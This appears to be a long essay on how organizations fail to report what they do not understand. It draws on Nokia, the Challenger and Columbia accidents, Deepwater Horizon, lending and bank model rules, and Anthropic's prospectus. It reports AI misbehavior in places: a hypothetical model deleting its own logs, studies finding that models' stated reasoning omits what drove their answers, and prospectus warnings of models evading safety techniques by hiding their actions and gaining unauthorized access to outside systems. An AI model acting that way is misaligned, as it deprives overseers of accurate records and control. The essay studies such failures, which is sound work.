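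In *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012), the sociologist Linsey McGoey argues that ignorance can also be useful, because it helps people and institutions command resources and deny liability after a crisis. Her main case is the American licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic that doctors later linked to liver failure. Physicians, regulators and the manufacturer ended up competing to claim they had known the least about the drug's safety.

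This incentive is strongest where liability depends on what a person knew. An executive who reads "we cannot say why the model deletes its logs" and approves the release has taken a documented risk, while one who never received the message can later say so. A general admission that all neural networks are poorly understood is much less risky to receive, because it does not tell the executive about the logs. Not knowing is not always a defense, however. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that willful blindness can count as knowledge, but only if a person believes that a fact very probably exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. That could cover an executive who cuts an engineer off in mid-sentence, but not one who never wondered about the problem. Both could be liable where liability depends on what someone should have known.

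Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a manager avoided a fact or staff hid it. Keil and colleagues describe CONFIRM, a failed $125 million reservation system for hotels and rental cars. Senior managers said they were surprised and blamed employees for not disclosing its true state in time. They may have been telling the truth, but managers who had preferred not to know would have said the same.

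### Fear at two levels at Nokia

Nokia's share of world smartphone sales fell from about half in 2007 to about a third in 2010, and the company later left the phone business. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, trace part of this decline to middle managers who made their technical reports sound more favorable and top managers who were relieved to believe them. They conducted 76 interviews between 2012 and 2014 with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They separately asked people at different levels about the same events and compared the answers with internal documents where they could.

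Nokia's top managers learned of the iPhone about a year before its launch, and the chief executive pressed for a touch screen in meeting after meeting. But the managers wrongly believed that their software teams could catch up much faster than the teams themselves thought possible. Nokia's phones ran on Symbian, an aging operating system that developers found difficult to work with, and its planned replacement, MeeGo, was years away.

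Vuori and Huy's explanation is that the two groups feared different things. Top managers feared competitors and investors. One recalled being unable to say publicly that Symbian was no good, for fear of hurting sales. Top managers demanded faster results without telling middle managers how serious the threat was. Middle managers worried little about Apple, partly because executives dismissed the iPhone in public, but they feared their superiors and one another. Many had seen the chairman shout at people or heard about it. *What Could Have Saved Nokia, and What Can Other Companies Learn?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by the same researchers, reports that managers feared losing status in the company more than losing their jobs.

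One software manager told Vuori and Huy that when someone objected to an impossible schedule, somebody else always agreed to it, and top management then cut the objector's responsibilities. Another remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the data points on a chart so that executives would see better progress. A unit that expected to be late would wait for another unit to admit a delay first, then quietly take an extra six weeks.

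These reports changed decisions. A top manager recalled that phones came out one or two years late, but in conversation were always described as one or two months from completion. Nobody would start a six-month improvement on a product that should be ready in two months. Top managers kept giving priority to new phones over the underlying software, which was a reasonable choice if the reports were true.

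Nokia's staff mostly concealed bad news that they understood, but some also seem to have concealed ignorance. One top manager said that when competition moved from hardware to software, employees quickly learned the new vocabulary and became "quasi-experts", whose understanding turned out to be "only skin deep". The top team was poorly placed to notice because it had no real software expertise. A middle manager said that embellished reports got through for this reason.

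Vuori and Huy use Apple for comparison. Steve Jobs also feared competitors and scared his subordinates, but he worked closely enough on the iPhone's technology that they could not easily mislead him. If this comparison is right, fear distorts technical reports mainly when the person receiving them cannot check them. But Vuori and Huy based their account of Apple on a biography and press reports, so the comparison is suggestive but does not amount to a second case study.

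The Nokia evidence has weaknesses. The interviews took place after Nokia's collapse, when middle managers may have found it more comfortable to blame frightening bosses than their own mistakes. Vuori and Huy showed their account to 23 of their interviewees, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 former top and middle managers and specifically invited disagreement. Only 37 (11%) replied, and 34 of them supported the main findings. Documents from before the collapse are more persuasive, such as a 2007 consultant's report that identified a lack of courage as a particular problem at Nokia. None of this evidence shows how much of Nokia's decline came from fear and how much from an old operating system that would have been hard to replace even with perfect reporting.

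### What makes people speak up

Supervisors can apparently reduce staff silence. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. Their main finding, according to NYU Stern's announcement *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, is that people who feel they have little power speak up less, and that this effect is significantly weaker when they consider their supervisor open to input. This is encouraging because a manager can become more approachable without reorganizing the company. But the announcement doesn't give the size of the effect, and a statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter in practice.

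*Can we talk?* (Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues, 2021) surveyed employees of a large healthcare organization over three weeks and found a compatible result. Employees who had a good relationship with their supervisor felt more empowered, and empowered employees withheld less bad news. The link was stronger where there was less tendency to put the bottom line above everything else. The paper's definition of withholding includes equivocation, when someone mentions a problem but leaves out the ugly details, so it covers the softened version of the log-file report. Again, the direction of cause is uncertain, since supervisors may get on better with employees who are already frank with them.

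*Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018) describes Vuori and Huy's later research on how Nokia recovered as it moved away from phones. The board enforced new norms for conversations with top managers, which increased trust. It also had the managers generate many options instead of defending a single plan, and nudged them to look at data that contradicted their instincts. These measures targeted executives directly, while the other studies treat executives' openness only as something subordinates perceive. The board introduced the measures during a crisis that had already discredited the old strategy, and a successful company's board might find them much harder to introduce.

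Managers who encourage staff to report bad news also have to respond to it. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article summarizing a review of status-reporting research, notes that senior executives often ignore bad news when employees report it. An engineer who is thanked for raising the log files, then sees the release go ahead unchanged without any explanation, learns that raising them was safe but pointless. A quarter of the people Milliken and her coauthors interviewed gave futility as a reason for staying silent.

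### Whether ignorance is harder to report than bad news

Almost all of this research measures complaints or bad news rather than admissions of ignorance. The software studies examine whether managers slant a status they think they know. A reply of "I can't tell what state this project is in" counts as neither error nor bias. Edmondson's 1999 survey comes closer because it asked whether team members found it difficult to ask one another for help, but asking a teammate for help differs from telling an executive that nobody has an answer.

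Ignorance is probably harder to report than bad news. The students in Rosen and Tesser's experiment had nothing to do with the news they carried, whereas an engineer who cannot explain a fault is partly reporting on their own work. The admission also breaks the rule that staff should bring data or a solution. Unlike bad news, which is definite, it gives the manager little to act on, so speaking up feels futile. Someone hiding a known delay also has to worry that it will come out, while an engineer who offers a plausible guess about the log files may never be found wrong.

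But some things make it easier to admit ignorance. The admission need not accuse anyone. Milliken's participants most often avoided discussing the poor performance of a colleague or boss, and saying "we don't know why the model does this" criticizes neither. Most participants who could speak up about only some issues said they could discuss specific tasks and projects, which would normally include the log files. The admission also may not distress the person who hears it. In a research group, a colleague may find an unexplained result very interesting and offer to help.

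Whether admitting ignorance also counts as bad news probably depends on timing. Three months before a release, an engineer can mention over lunch that she can't explain the missing logs. Two days before it, the same admission could delay a release that executives have promised to customers by a certain date, so it is also bad news. The engineer then has all the reasons to stay silent that the research on bad news describes, as well as the embarrassment of having no answer. If so, people would find it hardest to speak up when a decision depends on what they say.

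Researchers could test this with the hypothetical scenarios that software studies already use. Half of the participants would read that a model deletes its logs because a clean-up script runs too early, and the other half would read that it deletes them just as often for no known reason. Within each group, the release would be either two days or three months away. Comparing how many people in each of the four conditions chose to tell the head of the release would separate the effect of not knowing the cause from the effect of a close release date.

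## How summaries and labels make an unexplained fault look understood

Suppose the engineer reports the deleted logs and adds that she can't explain the deletions or say how often customers will see them. Her team lead has eleven other issues to report and writes "logs deleted in 1.5% of test runs, investigation continuing". The safety staff enter this in a table of known problems as "minor logging issue (1.5%)". An executive who reads the table sees a small problem that somebody has measured. Each person could defend their version as a fair summary of the one before.

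March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient can no longer check the reasoning and can only decide how far to trust the person who did it. Uncertainty absorption also occurs when a company reduces a staff survey to one line in a public report. Organizations need it, since an executive who received every test record would have no time to decide anything. But it doesn't depend on fear or ambition, so it can remove an admission of ignorance even in a company whose staff are entirely candid.

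### How much survives the climb

In the 1960s, the economists Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs wrote about how messages lose content as they move through a bureaucracy. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) models a firm in which each level carries out only a fixed fraction of what the level above intended. The same arithmetic applies to caveats passed upward. If each level keeps a share *a* of the caveats it receives, *n* levels keep *a* to the power *n*. Managers who each keep 90% of the caveats look careful, but after five levels only 59% remain. If each keeps 80%, 33% remain. For a single admission, such as the engineer's, these figures are the chances that it reaches the top.

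The model assumes that each manager drops caveats at random, independently of the others. In practice, managers in one company tend to drop the same ones. Suppose all five cut every caveat that has no number, and this removes 20% of caveats. The other four then keep everything the first one keeps, so 80% of caveats reach the top instead of 33%. But admissions such as "we cannot say why" never reach the top, because they have no number.

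Shared habits also make it less useful to send a caveat by two routes. If the routes are independent and each has a 33% chance of delivering the caveat, there is a 55% chance that at least one will. But if the managers on both routes apply the same rule, the chance stays at 33%.

By the same arithmetic, an alarm that skips levels is much more likely to reach the top. OpenAI's rule of paging the safety, security and research teams together replaces several steps with one. A manager can also restore a lost caveat by asking how the team arrived at 1.5%, but only after noticing that something is missing. In the model, a lost caveat leaves a visible gap, but in the log-file case a label fills the gap and the table looks complete.

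### What NASA did not know about its O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol had built. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reproduces enough memos, charts and interviews for a reader to follow the doubts about that joint from one level of the hierarchy to the next.

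Each booster consisted of steel segments stacked end to end, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint between them. The designers expected ignition pressure to tighten the joint and did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure instead. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design in memos in 1978 and 1979, but the commission found no reply to them.

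By 1980, NASA's list of critical parts put the joint in category 1R. The R stood for redundant, meaning that the second ring would hold if the first failed. But NASA wrote in the same entry that the second ring lost its seal once the pressure passed about 40% of the maximum, and that it was "not known" whether it would seal again. Anyone who sorted the list by category would see only that the part had a backup. NASA removed the R in December 1982, but some documents at Thiokol and Marshall kept it for years, and managers continued to believe that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

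Senior officials could admit in general terms that they did not understand something. In January 1984 James Abrahamson, who ran space flight at NASA headquarters, wrote to Marshall's director that the agency was flying motors whose basic design and test results it did not understand well. He asked for a plan to improve matters but did not mention damage to the O-rings, and the flights continued.

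The clearest case of uncertainty absorption came a year later, after a shuttle launched in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments. Thiokol's 18-page analysis for the next launch review concluded that low temperature had made such a leak more likely. By the time the review reached headquarters on February 21, the analysis had been reduced to a single chart that did not mention temperature. The chart's conclusion was "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had officially stopped counting on that redundancy two years earlier.

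Then in April 1985 a shuttle flew with a nozzle joint whose first ring never sealed. The ring lost 0.171 inches of rubber, although Thiokol's model allowed for 0.090 at most. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later called the resulting damage to the second ring an event "that we certainly did not understand". Yet about a week after the inspection, headquarters had an explanation. The leak check before launch had used too little pressure, so the putty in front of the ring could have hidden its failure to seal. Marshall responded by doubling the pressure.

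Some test data supported this account, which may have been partly right. But higher pressure in the leak check also blew more holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with nozzle-ring damage had already risen from 12% to 56% when Marshall raised the pressure from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, and it reached 88% at 200. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, noticed that the explanation left open the bigger question of why anyone still trusted the erosion model for the other joints if it had failed for the nozzle joint.

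Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had resolved the problem or justified an exception. He then waived it six times in a row. The program manager and headquarters knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The anomaly-tracking system should have alerted them, but the booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly. In December 1985, at Marshall's request, Thiokol proposed closing the problem in the tracking system while its engineers were still looking for a repair. When the commission asked the Thiokol manager Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error, but it took the O-rings off the agenda of the final reviews.

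Detail did reach headquarters once, which suggests that losing information on the way up was not the only problem. On August 19, 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials there on every known case of O-ring damage. They described the lack of a good second seal as "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and the officials accepted that conclusion. The commission later found that the briefing had been detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight.

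### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall well below freezing overnight. Their evidence about cold was worrying but limited. In a bench test, a squeezed ring had stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. But soot had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. On that evening's teleconference, someone asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness".

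Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. As he later told the Rogers Commission, "we just don't know how much further we can go" below that. This admission was specific, and it reached people who could act on it in time. Mulloy rejected the reasoning, and his Marshall colleague George Hardy said he was appalled. Thiokol's staff then talked among themselves for half an hour. Their senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend the launch.

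Normally a contractor had to show that its motor was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". When nobody understands a fault, the choice between these two rules determines the decision. Thiokol had no proof that the joint would seal at 31°F, its temperature the next morning, so the usual rule would have stopped the launch. The reversed rule allowed it because Thiokol also had no proof that the joint would fail. Even the accident would not have met that standard, because five of the joints held, as one commissioner remarked to Boisjoly.

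They could have made a stronger case from records they already had. The people on the call compared only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no obvious pattern with temperature. The commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. This would have given Boisjoly a number, though it would not have explained how the joint failed. A difficulty check of the kind Backus and Little propose would probably have shown that they could answer whether cold mattered but not how cold was too cold.

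From Marshall, the warning should have gone to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, and then to headquarters. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, did not pass it on, and he testified that the decision was his. His deputy, Judson Lovingood, had suggested alerting Aldrich. Around 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings.

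| Who | What they heard that night about the cold and the O-rings |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | All the available data, and that nobody could say how cold was too cold |
| Thiokol's managers | The same, directly from the engineers |
| Mulloy and Reinartz at Marshall | The data, the advice to wait for 53°F, and its reversal |
| William Lucas, Marshall's director | That some people at Thiokol had been concerned, and that the matter was resolved |
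| Aldrich, the launch director and the head of space flight | Nothing |

The doubt passed almost intact through two levels and then disappeared at one, which looks little like the steady loss that the loss model describes. According to the Online Ethics Center, Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager at the launch site, found out that Reinartz had not reported the engineers' concerns and told the commission about the teleconference. Speaking with hindsight after the accident, Lucas and the launch director both said they would have opposed the launch had they known what the engineers thought.

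### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. He found that people at NASA put the chance of a flight ending in disaster at from about 1 in 100, typical of working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, typical of management. At management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

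The flight record gave little support to the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Before the Challenger accident, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. A run of 24 safe flights would happen 79% of the time if the risk per flight were 1 in 100, and almost always if it were 1 in 100,000. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should have raised their confidence in the managers' figure only from 50% to 56%. By the end of the program in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

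Feynman's harshest criticism was that officials "behaved as if they understood" the erosion. For example, they claimed a safety factor of three because a ring in one experiment had failed only when cut as deep as its whole radius, and the erosion in flight had reached a third of that. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam was not supposed to crack at all, so the design has failed, and nobody can tell from this crack how deep the next one will go. Officials made a similar mistake with Thiokol's erosion model, which was a curve fitted to scattered data. They treated the curve as a limit, although some of the data was twice as high as the curve and some half as high.

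In a later lecture, Feynman (1987) described asking three engineers and a manager at Marshall to write down the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all put it at about 1 in 200. The manager was Lovingood, the deputy who had wanted to alert Aldrich. He wrote "Cannot quantify" and described how NASA studied reliability. Feynman told him he had weaseled and pressed him for a number, and Lovingood said 1 in 100,000. The story is usually told to show how out of touch managers were, but it also shows that Lovingood first declined to give a number and gave a very bad one only after an eminent questioner pressed him.

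The estimates also did not divide neatly by rank. For the same engines, Feynman's appendix records an estimate of 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, and 1 in 300 from engineers at Marshall. In the same agency, he found that the engineers and managers responsible for the shuttle's flight software communicated well and did not loosen their standards from one flight to the next.

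### "In-family" foam

Seventeen years later, NASA lost Columbia and another crew of seven as the shuttle returned to Earth. The official executive summary, carried by Spaceflight Now, traces the loss to a piece of insulating foam that came off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) believed that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

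Foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, although the shuttle's specifications did not allow it. Staff called foam strikes "in-family", which NASA defined as a problem previously experienced, analyzed and understood. They had experienced foam strikes and analyzed some of them, but they did not know why large pieces broke away or what one would do to the front edge of a wing. The definition also had an exception that let the program approve a problem as in-family if it had merely happened before. Readers therefore could not tell from the label whether anyone understood a problem or the program had only approved it.

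The label determined who worked on the problem and how urgently. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster. Managers did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly. They assigned a study of the cause, then let its deadline slip until after Columbia's launch. While Columbia was in orbit, mission leaders discussed the new strike mainly as a repair to make after landing.

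The engineers who assessed the damage during the flight had doubts, but their slides made some of them easy to miss. They used a program called Crater to estimate how deep the foam had cut into the wing's heat-resistant tiles. Crater was based on tests with pieces of about 3 cubic inches, but the engineers estimated the foam ramp at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. The title of the key slide was about the "conservatism" of the test data, and the warning that the strike was far outside the range of those data came in the last lines, in smaller type. Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of information, critiqued the slide for the board. The mission's managers, one level up, heard that there was no threat to the safety of the flight, and the board found that they focused on this answer rather than on the large uncertainties behind it.

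Some engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, which might have shown whether the wing was damaged. Managers wanted to know whether the pictures were a mandatory requirement. The engineers could not show that they were without first having the pictures. The board recognized this pattern from Challenger, when engineers also had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

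### Explanations that close the question

A label can hide the fact that nobody has an explanation. A substitute explanation, a plausible but untested account of why something happened, also gives people a reason to stop looking. Marshall's theory about the leak check partly did this. A purer example comes from the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people.

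That evening the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for it to rise again, which would probably mean something was leaking in. The pressure on the drill pipe kept climbing back, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The pressure on the kill line, a second pipe connected to the same space, should have matched it but stayed at zero.

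BP's two supervisors on the rig said after the accident that a senior member of the drilling crew had said he had seen this pressure on the drill pipe before and called it the "bladder effect". Heavy drilling mud above a rubber seal was supposedly pressing down on the seal and raising the pressure on the drill pipe beneath it. The supervisors repeated the test on the kill line, saw no flow for 30 minutes, and accepted the well as sound. Drilling experts consulted by the national commission that investigated the spill dismissed the bladder effect. Pressure coming through the seal should also have appeared on both pipes, so the effect could not explain what the crew had seen.

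The evidence for who said what is one-sided, because the man the supervisors named died in the explosion. But whoever proposed it, the bladder effect had features that make an explanation persuasive: a technical name, a mechanism that was easy to picture, and apparently a source with long experience. It also made a failed test count as a pass. Saying "We don't know why the gauges disagree" would have meant more hours of work on a well that was already over budget and behind schedule.

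Tools built to explain AI systems can have the same effect. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used two popular tools that chart how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. They watched 11 practitioners work with a dataset that they had seeded with common errors, then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, but many trusted them anyway. Some noticed a suspicious pattern and used the chart to explain it away. The tools dealt with much simpler models than today's, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but people are still tempted to trust explanations they don't understand.

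An engineer can ask a language model why it did something and get a fluent answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared one such answer with the model's internal workings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which had little to do with what the network had computed.

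Researchers disagree about how far engineers can rely on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. METR, an independent evaluator, objected later that year that these hints were so easy to use that a model had no need to reason about them. When METR made the hints harder, the models' written reasoning almost always showed that they had used them. Both results come from models that companies have since replaced. Together they suggest that written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. It remains unclear whether a quick, odd action like deleting a file would leave any trace there.

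In the log-file case, the engineer might ask the model why it deleted its logs and get the answer "freeing disk space". If she copies this into the report, the entry lists a cause, and the team lead has no reason to ask for another week. Until someone tests the model's answer, the honest entry is "cause unknown", with that answer listed as a hypothesis.

### Whether anyone was hiding anything

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the Challenger documents. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed what they wrote, rather than covering up the problem. She called what happened normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of an anomaly as normal because it has not yet caused disaster. Each time the O-rings suffered more damage than expected, engineers and managers analyzed it together,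 found some remaining margin and recorded the damage as acceptable. They then judged the next flight by that new standard.

The best evidence for this view dates from before the accident, when nobody had a reason to prepare a defense. The Rogers Commission concluded from correspondence of the time that Marshall's project managers believed they had ample margin. The headquarters official who signed a 1983 waiver for the joint recalled that people in the program considered the booster one of their "least worrisome" components. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, because the second ring should seal during the first fraction of a second. Managers who wanted to hide the problem would also have been unwise to sign and circulate so many documents about it.

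The evidence for knowing concealment comes mainly from the last months. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission believed that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous and had failed to inform senior officials. These are two very different charges. In support of the first, Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-rings and that the launch reviews would show it, but the commission searched the reviews for Challenger's flight and found no mention of them. The commission was also troubled by what it saw as Marshall's habit of keeping serious problems inside the center. Mulloy maintained that the issue belonged to his level, that his level had resolved it, and that it broke no launch rule.

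Vaughan's account fits the years from 1981 to 1985 well. It is less convincing about the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers had just told Marshall that they did not know whether the joint would work. It is somewhat hard to believe that Mulloy and Reinartz could discuss this for two hours and then telephone Aldrich about the ships without thinking of the joint. But they would have made the same call whether they sincerely believed the matter was closed or wanted to keep it closed, and the record does not show which.

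The evidence from Columbia is also mixed. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, wrote in an e-mail to her superior during the flight that NASA's rationale for flying after the October foam strike had been "lousy". So at least one senior manager could see that there was little basis for accepting that strike, and telling her superior suggests she wasn't trying to conceal this. But she went on treating the new strike as no danger to the crew, so people can apparently rely on a label even when they doubt the argument for it.

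In his lecture, Feynman guessed that NASA's leaders had promised Congress a cheaper and more reliable shuttle than they could deliver, and that they preferred not to hear from engineers who knew better. He said this was only a theory and that many people had told him it was wrong. His theory resembles the strategic ignorance that McGoey describes, in which leaders don't have to hide a fact that never reaches them.

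Boeing's Starliner capsule shows that people can also accept a fault while openly admitting that they don't understand it. Thrusters failed on both of its test flights without a crew. Several failed again in June 2024, as the capsule approached the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. Its two astronauts had planned to stay for eight days but stayed for nine months and came home in another company's spacecraft. When NASA released the findings of an independent investigation in February 2026, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that earlier inquiries had stopped short of the direct cause, treated the problem with a fix or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly", according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*.

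"Unexplained anomaly" is a more honest label than "in-family" because readers can see from it that the cause is unknown. NASA still put astronauts on the next flight, because nothing forced it to find the cause first. A category for unknown causes changes decisions only if putting a fault there stops or delays something. NASA also had a strong reason to carry on, because it wanted two companies able to take crews to the station. Investigators found that this goal at times overrode concerns about Starliner's technical problems, Aerospace America reported.

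## What regulators, courts and investors are told

An engineer who writes "we cannot say why the model deletes its logs" may face an awkward meeting with a manager, but the memo can do more damage if it leaves the company. If a hospital bought the model and lost records because of it, the hospital's lawyers would use the memo to argue that the company knowingly sold a product with an unexplained fault. Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars an injured party from using a repair made after an accident to prove fault, since companies might otherwise put repairs off. The rule does not cover a memo written before the accident.

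In other settings, the same admission does a company no harm. A bank examiner may expect to find it in the file, and a company selling shares may be safer if it has made the admission. Staff decide what to write down, and lawyers advise them on what to leave out, partly according to who they expect to read it.

### Lenders that must give reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders must tell a rejected applicant the specific main reasons for the decision. Some lenders use models so complex that the lenders may be unable to identify those reasons. In a circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (CFPB, 2022), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that a lender may not use a complex model if that leaves it unable to give accurate reasons, and that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defense.

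The lender must name the factors that actually counted against the applicant, but it need not explain how or why. If the age of a car lowers the score, "age of automobile" is an acceptable reason even when the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. A lender could therefore use a model whose patterns nobody can explain, as long as the lender can tell which inputs drove each decision.

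The CFPB also said that lenders may use a sample form with a list of common reasons, but that they break the rule if they tick the closest one when the model did not use it. Explanation software only approximates the model, so a lender that relies on it has to confirm that the approximation is accurate. The bureau acknowledged that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry for it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation remain in force, so lenders must still give applicants accurate reasons for denying credit. However, lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the regulator would treat a model that cannot supply those reasons.

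Because the duty applies whether or not the lender understands its model, executives gain little from the strategic ignorance that McGoey describes, but they can still gain from having no written record of the problem. Suppose a lender could replace an opaque model for $2 million and would pay $10 million if the regulator caught it sending inaccurate reasons. With a 5% chance of getting caught, keeping the model costs $0.5 million on average, so the lender keeps it. An internal memo admitting that nobody can identify the reasons might raise the chance to 50% and the average cost to $5 million. The lender would then replace the model, as the law intends. An executive who foresees this would prefer that the analyst never wrote the memo, because it raises the lender's expected cost from $0.5 million to $2 million. If examiners tested models themselves and caught one offender in five, keeping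 the model would cost $2 million on average even without a memo, as much as replacing it, and the executive would have little reason to discourage the memo.

### Banks that record what a model cannot do

Bank supervisors, by contrast, expect banks to admit the limits of their models. In guidance known as SR 11-7, issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and another banking agency asked banks to document those limits and have independent staff challenge the models. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps both ideas.

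"Effective challenge" is the agencies' term for critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A reviewer would need roughly the same qualities for the difficulty check that Backus and Little propose. A bank's validators are paid to find out what a model can't do, so a page of limitations is evidence that they have done good work. A developer may still be tempted to guess, but the validators have a professional interest in exposing the guess.

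The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies also advise that when a bank urgently needs a model before anyone has finished validating it, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people who have a stake in it, and consider restricting its use. Here the agencies come close to asking for a specific admission, since their advice concerns one model and the decision whether to use it.

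The guidance has little force, however. The agencies say they will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which acts on its own, because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should govern these tools through their ordinary risk management, even though they are probably the models that bank staff are least able to explain. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that the agencies plan to request information about them.

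Known limitations are easier to document than results nobody can explain. A validator can write "Not tested on loans above $1 million" after comparing the test data with the intended use. To write "It rejects twice as many applicants on Mondays and we don't know why," someone must have noticed the pattern, looked for a cause and failed to find one. A bank could therefore document dozens of limitations and still omit an unexplained result.

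### Anthropic's 93 pages of warnings

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the filing misstated something important or left out a fact they needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. It is hard to sue a company over a loss it warned about, so lawyers list nearly every danger they can think of. The Securities and Exchange Commission discourages warnings that could apply to any company, but a company seldom suffers for including too many.

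Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Risk factors filled 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the filing of SpaceX, a rival in AI (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section ran to about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

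Several of the warnings Anthropic gave investors concern how well it can understand and predict its own models. It said that models are getting harder to monitor, and that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" now that models contribute to its research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models now get around some safety techniques more easily, in part by hiding their actions or aims. The company added that its ability to measure how well aligned the models are, meaning how well they act as their developers intend, "may decline as a result".

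The table tests whether four of the prospectus's statements amount to specific admissions.

| What Anthropic told investors | Which systems | Stated as | Specific admission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | AI in general | A possibility | No |
| Progress could outrun the company's ability to evaluate new models | Its future models | A possibility | No |
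| Models are better at circumventing some safety techniques, so measuring alignment may get harder | Its models as a group | A fact with a possible consequence | No, but it admits a weakness in the company's own tests |
| Four models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests | Four models | A fact | No, because it reports an event, not a gap in understanding |

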